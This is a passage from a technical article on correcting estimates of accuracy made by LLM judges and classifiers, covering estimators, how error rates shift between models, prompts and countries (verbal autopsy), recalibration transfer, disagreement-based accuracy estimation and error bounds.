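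Lee and colleagues calculate when inversion would beat the human labels alone. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, $J$ must be at least 0.71, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

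Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the estimators on newer Chatbot Arena votes, in which people chose between Claude Opus 4 and one of three other models. They used 10% of the 414 to 494 votes per pair as the reference set, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% interval was 76 to 96 percentage points wide for the inverted estimator, 35 to 44 for the difference estimator and 27 to 30 for the tuned version. For all three, the intervals contained the true rate in about 90% of splits or more.

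These results favour the tuned version, but they don't show that the judges were useful. The 41 to 49 human votes in the reference set would, by the usual formula, give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide without any judge. The judges' estimated $J$ was between 0.14 and 0.46, which probably explains why they added so little.

Tuning $\lambda$ makes the estimate worse if the true rate has changed. In the example where 75% of the reference answers are right, the best $\lambda$ for that reference set is 0.5. With that value, the tuned estimate is 67.5% when the true rate is 50%, compared with 60% from the plain difference estimator.

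With an old reference set, the choice between the plain difference estimator and inversion therefore depends on how much the true rate has changed. With the judge in the example and 200 reference answers, the difference estimator is more accurate on average if the rate has changed by less than about 10 points, because its bias of $0.4$ times the change is smaller than the noise that inversion adds. A larger reference set lowers that threshold because it reduces the noise but not the bias.

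## When error rates measured in one place are applied in another

People who have paid for a reference set usually want to apply the judge's error rates measured on it to the next model, prompt or country. Statisticians call this transporting the error rates. The judge's error rates may be different in the new setting.

Suppose an LLM judge grades agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, by reading the record of each run (the trajectory) and deciding whether the agent succeeded. On the reference set, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. A new agent succeeds in 60% of its runs, but the judge passes only 70% of those successes, while its specificity is still 0.8. It therefore passes $0.6\times 0.7+0.4\times 0.2=50\%$ of all runs. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the error rates from the reference set, changes this to $(0.5+0.8-1)/0.7=43\%$.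 The corrected rate is 17 points below the agent's true success rate, compared with 10 points for the raw pass rate.

### The transport bias

Ameur and colleagues derive a formula for this error. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the sensitivity and specificity on the reference set, with $J=q_1+q_0-1$, and let $q_1^*$ and $q_0^*$ be the judge's actual rates on the new agent's runs. The pass rate depends on the actual rates:

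$$p=\theta q_1^*+(1-\theta)(1-q_0^*).$$

The analyst puts this $p$ into the correction along with the old rates. Subtracting the true rate $\theta$, written as $\theta J/J$, leaves the bias:

$$B=\frac{p+q_0-1}{J}-\theta=\frac{\theta(q_1^*-q_1)+(1-\theta)(q_0-q_0^*)}{J}.$$

In the example, $B=0.6\times(0.7-0.9)/0.7=-17$ points. A larger reference set doesn't reduce this bias, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong sensitivity. The interval around 43% gets narrower and becomes more likely to exclude the true rate.

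The two terms in the numerator can also cancel. If the judge's specificity on the new agent's runs fell to 0.5, it would pass 62% of them and the corrected rate would be exactly 60%, even though the judge would be worse at recognising both successes and failures.

If agent $a$ is truly better than agent $b$, the corrected rates put them in the wrong order when

$$B_b-B_a>\theta_a-\theta_b.$$

Suppose a second agent succeeds in 50% of its runs and the old error rates hold for it, so its corrected rate is also 50%. It appears to beat the agent that succeeds 60% of the time, because that agent's corrected rate is 17 points too low and the true difference is only 10 points. The raw pass rates were already in the wrong order, at 55% for the second agent and 50% for the first. When every agent is corrected with the same pair of error rates and $J$ is positive, the correction can widen the gaps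 between agents, but it preserves the order of their pass rates and so can't repair a wrong ranking.

### Errors that depend on the kind of run

Suppose a judge isn't told which agent produced a run, and it correctly marks 95% of short successful runs and 45% of long ones as successful. In the reference set, 90% of the successful runs are short, so the judge's sensitivity is $0.9\times 95+0.1\times 45=90\%$. Only half of the new agent's successful runs are short, so the judge's sensitivity falls to $0.5\times 95+0.5\times 45=70\%$, even though it grades each run the same way as before.

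Ameur and colleagues express the change in sensitivity as a covariance over the successful runs in the reference set:

$$q_1^*-q_1=\text{Cov}\left(w(x),s(x)\right).$$

Here $s(x)$ is the judge's sensitivity on runs of kind $x$, and $w(x)$ is the density ratio, 0.56 for short runs and 5 for long ones. The covariance is zero if the judge is equally sensitive on all kinds of run, or if the new agent's successes have the same mix of kinds. In either case, the measured sensitivity applies to the new agent even if the judge is inaccurate.

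Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't generally solve the problem. With three independent verdicts per run, sensitivity rises from 95% to 99% on short runs but falls from 45% to 43% on long ones, because voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely. If a single verdict has a specificity of 80% on every run, the bias in the example shrinks only from $-17.1$ to $-16.4$ points.

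Some evidence suggests that real judges do much worse on long runs. AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, 2025) contains runs by web-browsing agents, with experts' labels and automatic judges' verdicts. Ameur and colleagues quote an earlier analysis of these data that sorted the runs into thirds by length. Sensitivity fell between the shortest third and the third with long or capped runs, from 88% to 36% for GPT-4o, from 88% to 48% for GPT-4o-mini and from 84% to 18% for a judge labelled AER. In that analysis, correcting each agent's success rate with error rates measured on the other agents' runs gave biases ranging from $+9.7$ to $-18.6$ points.

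Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they note that it doesn't show that length itself causes the drop. For example, long runs may come from harder tasks or from agents that got stuck and recovered. The two named judges also date from 2024, and newer models may handle long records better.

Ameur and colleagues' own benchmark has four agents and 250 repetitions. They gave the correction the exact average error rates for the reference set, so any remaining error came from applying those rates outside that set. The corrected success rates were wrong by 16.8 points on average and by up to 24.5 points for one agent. Only 1.6% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate, and the corrected rates never ranked all four agents correctly. When the correction used the exact error rates for each kind of run, the average error fell to 1.8 points. These figures are semi-synthetic,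 and Ameur and colleagues say that a test on real agents with live judges is still needed. The benchmark shows how inaccurate the corrected rates can be when error rates vary this much, but not how often such variation occurs.

The obvious remedy is to correct each kind of run separately and average the results. In the example, suppose half of the new agent's runs are long and it succeeds in 60% of both kinds. The judge passes 65% of the short runs and 35% of the long ones, and the separate corrections are

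$$\frac{0.65-0.2}{0.75}=60\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.35-0.2}{0.25}=60\%.$$

This requires labelled successes and failures of every kind of run, and the number of kinds grows quickly. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds by combining four lengths, four task families and three levels of tool use. They counted a kind as covered if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 labels, the covered kinds made up only 21% of the target runs, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, the covered kinds made up 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the target runs kept the error at about 2 points.

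### Sharing a reference set between models and prompts

A team comparing two models can label only one model's answers and use the resulting error rates for both, which halves the labelling work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives the estimated difference in accuracy (Gemma minus Qwen) in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

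| Method | Maths (true difference $+0.3$) | Biology (true difference $+4.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | $-4.6$ ($-7.8$ to $-1.6$) | $-12.7$ ($-17.3$ to $-7.9$) |
| Inverted error rates, shared reference set | $-8.9$ ($-15.6$ to $-3.0$) | $-33.0$ ($-49.3$ to $-19.4$) |
| Inverted error rates, separate reference sets | $-3.7$ ($-17.6$ to $8.1$) | $-0.2$ ($-63.5$ to $52.8$) |
| Tuned difference estimator, separate reference sets | $-0.9$ ($-8.4$ to $5.9$) | $14.9$ ($5.9$ to $23.7$) |

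Gemma was better at biology, but the shared correction puts it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that clearly excludes the true difference. If both models get the same $q_0$ and $J$, the correction divides the raw difference by $J$, giving $(p_A-p_B)/J$. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers, so using that value for both models turns a raw difference of $-12.7$ points into about $-33$. On Gemma's answers, $J$ was only 0.09. The raw difference mostly reflected how differently the judge treated the two models, and the correction magnified it. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave $-21.8$.

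The paper therefore recommends reporting $\Delta J$, the difference in $J$ between the models, with an interval. For biology it was $-0.29$ ($-0.46$ to $-0.13$), a clear sign that the models shouldn't share a correction. For maths the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a significant difference between two models that were practically equal. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing when models are close. $\Delta J$ also misses differences in specificity between models with the same $J$. Calculating it requires labels for both models, so sharing the correction saves less labelling.

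Using separate reference sets avoids applying error rates measured in one place to another, but it doesn't fix a weak judge. The tuned difference estimator did well in maths and got the direction right in biology, but its biology interval just missed the true value. With separate sets, inversion gave an interval more than 100 points wide.

The same difficulty arises when researchers compare one prompt with another. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) describes an experiment in which six language models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims about them. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.92, which most researchers would consider good enough, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another.

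Those two rates come from only 38 and 21 responses, and the difference isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a more convincing check, Crayton used the same 300 combinations of model and question with several prompts, and had both the scorer and another LLM with a written rubric grade the responses. The scorer's labels showed 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a follow-up prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. The LLM rater's labels showed a difference of only 2.3 points, which is consistent with no difference. If the rater was right, the scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), but no human checked these labels.

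Crayton also tried correcting the difference between another pair of prompts, using separate error rates for each prompt, each estimated from 48 labelled responses. The prompts differed by 11.3 points according to the scorer and 7.0 according to the rater. The corrected difference was 3.2, with an interval from $-14.6$ to 19.7, so the correction was too imprecise to be useful at that sample size.

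Measured error rates also depend on which cases are in the reference set. The same scorer had an F1 of 0.67 on a sample that deliberately included many difficult responses. Difficult cases are useful for finding a scorer's weaknesses, but error rates measured on them shouldn't be used to correct estimates for ordinary cases.

### Moving a recalibrated judge to a new task

Some users need calibrated probabilities for individual answers as well as a corrected total. For example, a judge might state a probability that each answer is right, with answers below 80% going to a human reviewer. A recalibration fitted on one task may not work on another.

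Afrin and Shihab tested this with thirteen judges on eight tasks, including maths, coding, summarising and general knowledge, with 40 answers per task. For each judge and each ordered pair of tasks, they fitted a recalibration on 24 labelled answers from the first task and scored it on 24 from the second. They repeated the test for eight of the judges on another model's answers, which made 1,176 transfers in total.

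They compared several kinds of recalibration, including temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of the judge's probability $s$ by $a$ and adds a constant, $b$, which temperature scaling leaves out:

$$\log\frac{g(s)}{1-g(s)}=a\log\frac{s}{1-s}+b.$$

A transfer counted as harmful if the recalibrated probabilities had a higher Brier score than the original ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The table gives the share of harmful transfers among the 448 in the main experiment.

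| Recalibration | Fitted on 24 labels from the old task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

The contrast Afrin and Shihab emphasise, between 34% and 9%, reflects a difference in methods as well as in the source of labels. For temperature scaling alone, labels from the new task reduced the harm rate only from 13% to 9%. Platt scaling probably transfers badly because it adapts more closely to the old task. In a fifth of the fits, $a$ was close to zero, so the recalibrated judge gave every answer nearly the same probability, roughly the accuracy on the old task.

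All these rates are imprecise. With 24 test answers, a recalibration can easily look helpful or harmful by chance, and the 448 transfers reuse the same eight judges and eight tasks. The 95% intervals, which account for this reuse, are 18% to 48% for the 34% figure and 0% to 24% for the 9% figure. The main experiment's judges were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Four stronger judges started with better probabilities, and Platt scaling fitted on the old task made those probabilities worse in 55% of transfers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, it made the probabilities worse on average, whereas Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels never did harm.

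The accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of right answers on the two tasks, was a poor predictor of harm from recalibration. Its correlation with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval from $-0.09$ to 0.55, and 0.09 on the other model's answers. Estimating the gap also requires labels from the new task, and the gap can be zero even when the judge's probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose a judge rates half of the answers 25% likely to be right and half 75%, and is perfectly calibrated on the old task. On the new task, the answers rated 25% are right 75% of the time, and those rated 75% are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, so the gap is zero, but every probability is off by 50 points. The judge's own Brier score on the 16 new labels was a better warning sign, and it predicted the error after recalibration for both sets of answers.

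Adjustments that used no new labels did no better. Platt scaling did harm in 34% of transfers, with or without density-ratio weights. A classifier could tell the questions of two tasks apart almost perfectly, so there was hardly any overlap for the weights to use. After Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights, the weights were nearly equal and the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which would have looked reassuring on its own. The EM correction for label shift, which had only 16 unlabelled scores, did harm in 49% of transfers.

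### Testing a correction before reusing it

A small sample of target labels can show whether an old correction still works. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, build their method around such a test. Let $S$ be a cheap judge's score, $X$ other features of the answer such as its length, and $Y$ the score from a more expensive source. On one model's answers, they fit a function $f(S,X)$ that predicts $Y$. For each new model, they then test whether the average residual is zero:

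$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[Y-f(S,X)\right]=0.$$

If the average residual on the new model's answers is zero, the average of $f$ over those answers is an unbiased estimate of the model's average score. The paper recommends testing this with 50 to 200 labels per model. If the residual differs significantly from zero, it recommends either fitting $f$ again on the new model's answers or not reporting an absolute score.

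One experiment tested whether a correction to a cheap judge's scores, fitted on one model's answers, still works for other models. It used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and Llama 3.3 70B as the original model. The correction passed for three variants: the same model with another random seed, the same model with another system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a fourth, which had been instructed to give confusing, low-quality answers. The correction would have overrated that variant by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the variant would still have ranked last. The expensive scores used as the standard came from GPT-5, so the experiment checked one LLM's corrected scores against another LLM's scores.

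In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded its own programs, and unit tests supplied the correct answers. The average residual was $-0.065$, so the corrected scores were 6.5 points too high on average. Landesberg and Narayan suspect the judge favours its own output.

A biased correction can still pass the test. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 labels, their average has a standard error of 0.02, and at the significance level that Landesberg and Narayan used, the test rejects only averages beyond about 0.05. A correction that is off by 0.05, or 5 points, would pass about half the time. This makes the test too weak for comparing models that differ by 3 points. The test also checks only the average residual, so a correction that overrates long answers and underrates short ones could pass.

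One can also use the same labels to correct the estimate by adding the average residual to it, much as the difference estimator does. Landesberg and Narayan mention this option but prefer refitting, because adding a constant fixes only the average.

They also compared their method with inverting the error rates, using 9,999 pairs of answers with people's preferred answer as the correct label. When the reference and target data had the same mix of labels, their method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for inversion. But when they changed the share of "first answer wins" in the reference data to 30% or 70% and kept it at 51% in the target data, their method was off by 14 points, while inversion was off by less than 1 point on average. The conditional estimator has the same weakness as their method, so the choice between these two methods and inversion depends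 on whether the true rate or the judge's errors are more likely to have changed.

### Causes of death in different countries

Health statisticians have worked for longer than LLM evaluators on applying error rates measured in one place to another, and they have data from several countries. In many poorer countries, most deaths happen without a medical diagnosis, so interviewers ask the family about the dead person's symptoms (a "verbal autopsy") and an algorithm assigns a cause. Governments then use the share of deaths from each cause to plan their health services.

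The algorithms often learn from deaths in other countries. In *Regularized Bayesian transfer learning for population-level etiological distributions*, Datta, Fiksel and colleagues (2018) tested two of them, trained on cases from elsewhere, on child deaths in Tanzania. Some misclassification rates were 60% or more.

Retraining the algorithm locally isn't practical, because an interview has 200 to 350 questions and a country may have only 20 to 100 deaths with a reliable diagnosis. Datta and colleagues instead use those few deaths to estimate the algorithm's error rates, then correct the share of deaths it assigns to each cause with the same equations as for the chest X-rays. With five causes, they have 20 error rates to estimate.

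Even 20 is a lot for such a small sample, so Datta and colleagues pull the matrix of error rates towards the identity matrix, which represents an algorithm that makes no errors. With no local labels, their method returns the algorithm's raw shares, and the correction grows as evidence of errors accumulates. This prevents wild estimates, but a country with very few labels gets nearly the raw shares, however wrong they are.

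The Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance network (CHAMPS) later provided more labels. It takes small tissue samples from children who have died in several African and South Asian countries, and a panel of experts determines the cause of each death. Researchers at first pooled the data from all the countries to estimate one set of error rates, which they used to correct national figures for Mozambique. *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues, 2023) showed that the error rates differ considerably between countries, so pooling can bias the correction.

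An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose infections cause 30% of newborn deaths in two countries. The algorithm recognises 31% of them in the first country and 6% in the second, and it wrongly labels 5% of other deaths as infections in both. It therefore reports 12.8% and 5.3%. If the pooled sensitivity is 20%, then $J=0.15$ and the corrected shares are

$$\frac{0.128-0.05}{0.15}=52\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.053-0.05}{0.15}=2\%.$$

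Estimating each country separately would avoid this, but there aren't enough data. The 2023 analysis had 570 newborn deaths from six countries and five causes, which is fewer than four deaths for each combination of country, true cause and verdict. Pramanik and colleagues therefore look for a simpler pattern in the errors. In their basic model, the algorithm recognises true cause $i$ by design with probability $a_i$. Otherwise it picks a cause $j$ with probability $\alpha_j$, whatever the true cause is. They call $\alpha_j$ the pull of cause $j$. The chance of verdict $j$ given true cause $i$ is then

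$$\phi_{ii}=a_i+(1-a_i)\alpha_i,\qquad \phi_{ij}=(1-a_i)\alpha_j\quad(j\ne i).$$

For example, suppose the algorithm recognises 10% of infections by design, the pull of infection is 0.2 and the pull of premature birth is 0.5. Its sensitivity for infection is then $0.1+0.9\times 0.2=28\%$, and it attributes $0.9\times 0.5=45\%$ of infection deaths to premature birth. With five causes, the model has 9 parameters instead of 20. It also predicts that the ratio between two wrong verdicts is the same for every true cause, which was roughly true in the pooled CHAMPS data.

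The full model allows departures from this pattern and differences between countries, but only as far as the data support them. The more labelled deaths a country has, the closer its estimated error rates are to those observed there, rather than to the shared pattern.

Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms*, applied this model to three algorithms, using data on 1,379 newborn deaths and 1,080 deaths of older children under five. One algorithm's sensitivity for newborn infections ranged from 6% in South Africa to 31% in Kenya, partly because it checks causes in a fixed order and infection comes near the end. It presumably misses more infections in places where babies who die of them more often show signs of a cause earlier in the order. The link between infection and its symptoms would then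 depend on which other illnesses are common, whereas label shift requires that link to stay the same.

Compared with pooling, the country-specific model reduced the average distance between estimated and observed error rates by 34% to 38% for newborns and by 13% to 24% for older children. But the comparison uses the deaths the model was fitted to, and a more flexible model nearly always fits its own data better. The reduction is therefore good evidence that error rates differ between countries, but weaker evidence that the corrected national figures are closer to the truth. *VA-Calibration* (2026) states that correction improves predictions on data outside the sample but produces wider intervals.

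With Mozambique's own error rates, the correction raised the estimated share of newborn deaths from infection and lowered the shares from premature birth and complications during delivery. Among older children, it raised the share from malaria and lowered the share from pneumonia. Nobody can check these changes directly because the true national shares are unknown.

Even within one country, error rates may be measured in one setting and applied in another. The reference deaths in the 2023 analysis took place in hospitals, whereas the Mozambique survey recorded deaths in the community, where families may have seen different symptoms and had less contact with doctors. The reference diagnoses are also imperfect. *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* puts their agreement with full autopsies at about 75%, so some of the algorithms' apparent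 errors may be errors in the reference diagnoses.

For countries without any CHAMPS data, Pramanik and colleagues provide error rates centred on the pooled ones, with an uncertainty that reflects how much the observed countries differ. This represents the uncertainty better than applying the pooled rates as if they were exact. But the width of the interval is estimated from just seven countries, and it is reliable only if the new country is no more unusual than they are.

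## Comparing several models on the same unlabelled data

A user without a trustworthy reference set can still run a second model on the same data. If a question has one correct answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, they may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake.

### What disagreement proves

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be two models' error rates on the target data, and let $d$ be the share of cases on which they disagree. Then

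$$|e_1-e_2|\le d\le e_1+e_2.$$

Two classifiers that disagree about 12% of chest X-rays have an average error rate of at least 6%, and their error rates differ by at most 12 points. Disagreement sets no useful upper limit on the average, because both classifiers could be wrong about the other 88%.

With two classes, exactly one model is right in every disagreement. If $s$ is the share of cases that both models get wrong, then

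$$e_1+e_2=d+2s.$$

We can measure the models' disagreement, $d$, on unlabelled data, but not their shared errors, $s$. In world B of the sepsis clinic example, if a second model also predicts "no sepsis" for all 200 clinic patients, these patients add 18 points to $s$ and nothing to $d$. A method that estimates an error rate from disagreement therefore has to assume something about the shared errors.

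### Disagreement between two training runs

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same neural network twice on the same data, changing only its random starting weights or the order of the training examples. The rate at which the two copies disagreed on test images was close to their error rate. With 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, copies with different starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of the test images and disagreed on 30.7%. Copies trained instead on separate images were wrong on 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%.

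They prove that the two rates are equal on average if the training runs, taken together, are calibrated. This means that if a share $q$ of all possible runs assign a case to some class, a share $q$ of such cases really belong to it. Take the X-rays that 80% of runs call healthy and 20% call diseased. Two random runs disagree on $2\times 0.8\times 0.2=32\%$ of them. If 80% of these X-rays really are healthy, a random run is wrong about 20% of the healthy ones and 80% of the diseased ones, so its error rate is

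$$0.8\times 20\%+0.2\times 80\%=32\%.$$

If only 60% are healthy after a shift, the error rate rises to $0.6\times 20+0.4\times 80=44\%$, but the runs still disagree on 32%.

The condition is nearly the same as the one for average confidence, and users can't check it without target labels either. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when users most need the estimate. Unlike average confidence, disagreement needs only the predicted classes, so it works even when a model returns no confidence.

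Jiang and colleagues also tried the method on photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks that were first trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error rate in most combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. A user could not have identified these exceptions from the unlabelled images.

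### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, don't assume that disagreement equals error. They look at how much less often models agree on the target data than on the source data. Earlier researchers had plotted many models' target accuracy against their source accuracy and found that, on a suitable scale, the points often lie on a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that for neural networks the agreement between pairs of models usually follows almost the same line. Agreement requires no labels, so a user can fit the line and then read accuracy from it:

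1. Run at least three models on the source and target data, and record how often each pair agrees on each.
2. Convert every agreement rate with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84.1% becomes 1.
3. Fit a line through the pairs: $\Phi^{-1}(\text{target agreement})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source agreement})+b$.
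4. Apply $a$ and $b$ to a model's measured source accuracy, and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84.1% of the source data and 69.1% of the target data, and another pair agrees on 93.3% and 81.6%. On the probit scale, the first pair's agreement is 1.0 on the source data and 0.5 on the target data, and the second pair's is 1.5 and 0.9. The line through these two points has slope $a=0.8$ and intercept $b=-0.3$. A model with 90% source accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. Applying the same line gives $0.8\times 1.28-0.3=0.724$, so the model's estimated target accuracy is about 77%.

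This simple version is called ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair is from the line. Write $z_i$ for model $i$'s accuracy and $g_{ij}$ for the agreement between models $i$ and $j$, both on the probit scale. For every pair,

$$\frac{z_i^T+z_j^T}{2}=g_{ij}^T+a\left(\frac{z_i^S+z_j^S}{2}-g_{ij}^S\right).$$

Every term on the right side of the equation is known. Each pair of models gives one equation, so three models give three equations for their three unknown accuracies. With more models, ALine-D estimates the accuracies by least squares. If a pair agrees less often on the target data than the line predicts, ALine-D lowers the estimates for both models.

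Baek and colleagues tested this on image collections, using dozens to hundreds of networks for each. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated accuracy in percentage points. The last column gives the error when the agreement rate itself is used as the estimate.

| Target data | $R^2$ of agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
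| CIFAR-10, another new collection | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Cancer tissue from other laboratories | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

ALine-D is only slightly better than ATC where the line fits, and on ImageNet it is worse. Its main advantage is that the user can see without labels when accuracy doesn't follow a line, because agreement doesn't follow one either, as in the last two rows. Baek and colleagues report that ALine-D beats earlier methods even in these cases, but average confidence, with an error of 4.46 points, did slightly better on the wildlife cameras.

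A good fit doesn't guarantee a good estimate, though. In the second row, the agreement rates lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.84, but the accuracy line has a slope of 0.77. The difference is statistically significant, and the estimates were nearly 4 points off. The estimates would be much worse under pure concept shift, because every pair of models would agree exactly as often as before, so a perfectly fitting line would predict no change in accuracy.

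Whether the method works also depends on the kind of model. Baek and colleagues found that for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods, agreement didn't follow the same line as accuracy. A user doesn't have to train many networks, though. Copies saved at intervals during a single training run gave estimation errors of 2.2 points on the first set of new CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.6 points on the new ImageNet photographs.

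### Models that start from the same pretrained network

Most recent systems are made by fine-tuning a large pretrained model, which means training it briefly for a particular task. Several fine-tuned copies of one model may make nearly the same mistakes on new data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: a random final layer, a different order of training examples, or a different random subset of them. Only the random final layer reliably put agreement on the same line as accuracy. With the other two, the copies agreed almost as often on the target data as on the source data, so the line underestimated the fall in accuracy.

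The errors in this study are percentages of the true value, not percentage points. For CLIP, a model that links images and text, the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 14.6% with random final layers, 37.0% with reordered data and 35.9% with random subsets.

Fine-tuned copies of different language models also worked. When models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia articles were given questions about Amazon reviews, ALine-D's error was 3.6%, compared with 24.4% for ATC. But on newly collected ImageNet photographs, ATC's error was lower, at 3.0% compared with 8.4%. The comparison also leaves out shifts where the agreement line had an $R^2$ of 0.95 or less. This is fair if users would discard those estimates, but it makes the method look more widely useful than it is.

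The line did not hold when different pretrained models answered without any fine-tuning. This is a serious limitation, because people mostly use chatbots and LLM judges that way. The largest language models in the study had 7 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about current models.

### An upper bound from a deliberate critic

Some users would accept a less precise number if it were rarely too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on the source data and to disagree with it as often as possible on the target data. If $\epsilon(h,h')$ is the share of cases on which the model $h$ and the critic $h'$ disagree, the disagreement discrepancy is

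$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_T(h,h')-\epsilon_S(h,h').$$

Now put the correct answers $y^*$ in the critic's place. Disagreeing with them is the same as being wrong, so $R_T=R_S+\Delta(h,y^*)$. Nobody knows $\Delta(h,y^*)$, but if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, then with probability $1-\delta$

$$R_T\le \hat R_S+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}.$$

For example, suppose a model is wrong on 10% of the source data, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of the source data and 24% of the target data, so the discrepancy is 20 points. With 10,000 cases from each dataset and $\delta=1\%$, the last term, which allows for sampling error, is 3.4 points, so the target error is at most 33.4%. With only 68 target cases, as in some of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, this term exceeds 18 points.

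The bound holds in the sepsis clinic example. A critic could predict "sepsis" for all 200 clinic patients and copy the model's predictions for everyone else. It would disagree with the model on 20% of the target data and hardly any of the source data, which held only a handful of clinic patients. The bound would be about 30% plus the sampling term, which is above the error rate in both world A (10%) and world B (26%). This works only because the record shows which clinic a patient came from. Without that information, the critic couldn't make different predictions for these patients than for similar patients in the source data, and the bound could be far too low.

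The bound relies on the assumption that the correct answers don't produce a larger discrepancy than the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg use critics that are linear functions of the model's raw scores or internal features. They argue that the correct answers weren't chosen to make a particular model fail, so a critic trained to do that should usually produce a larger discrepancy. They also point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. Checking it therefore requires the missing labels.

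The table shows results from eleven image benchmarks for models trained in the ordinary way. The last column gives the share of shifts in which the true error was no higher than the estimate.

| Method | Mean absolute error (points) | True error covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Critic using raw scores | 15.0 | 99% |
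| Critic using raw scores, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 | 100% |

Even ATC, the best confidence method, was usually too optimistic. It underestimated the error in 70% of these shifts, while an estimate with no tendency in either direction would be too low in about half of them. The critic corrects this, but its estimate of the error is much higher.

Coverage for the raw-score critic dropped to 75% when developers had used domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target data look alike to the model. It is then harder for a critic to agree with the model on source data while disagreeing with it on target data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a poorly trained critic can also miss the largest possible disagreement, which makes the bound look tighter and may make it invalid.

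### How three judges can identify the true rate

Verdicts from three LLM judges that grade answers as right or wrong can be used to estimate the true rate of right answers without labels or even a reference set, provided the judges' mistakes are conditionally independent. This means that among the right answers, one judge's verdict must carry no information about another's, and the same must hold among the wrong answers. The verdicts are still correlated overall because all three judges pass right answers more often than wrong ones, and the strength of this correlation indicates how accurate the judges are.

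Ameur and colleagues set out the calculation. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\theta$ the true rate, $V_j$ judge $j$'s verdict (1 for a pass) and $\mu_j$ its pass rate. A judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones by $J_j$, so

$$V_j-\mu_j=J_j(Y-\theta)+\varepsilon_j,$$

where the noise terms $\varepsilon_j$ average zero and are independent once $Y$ is known. Multiply this expression for two judges and take the average. Every product that contains noise averages zero, which leaves the covariance

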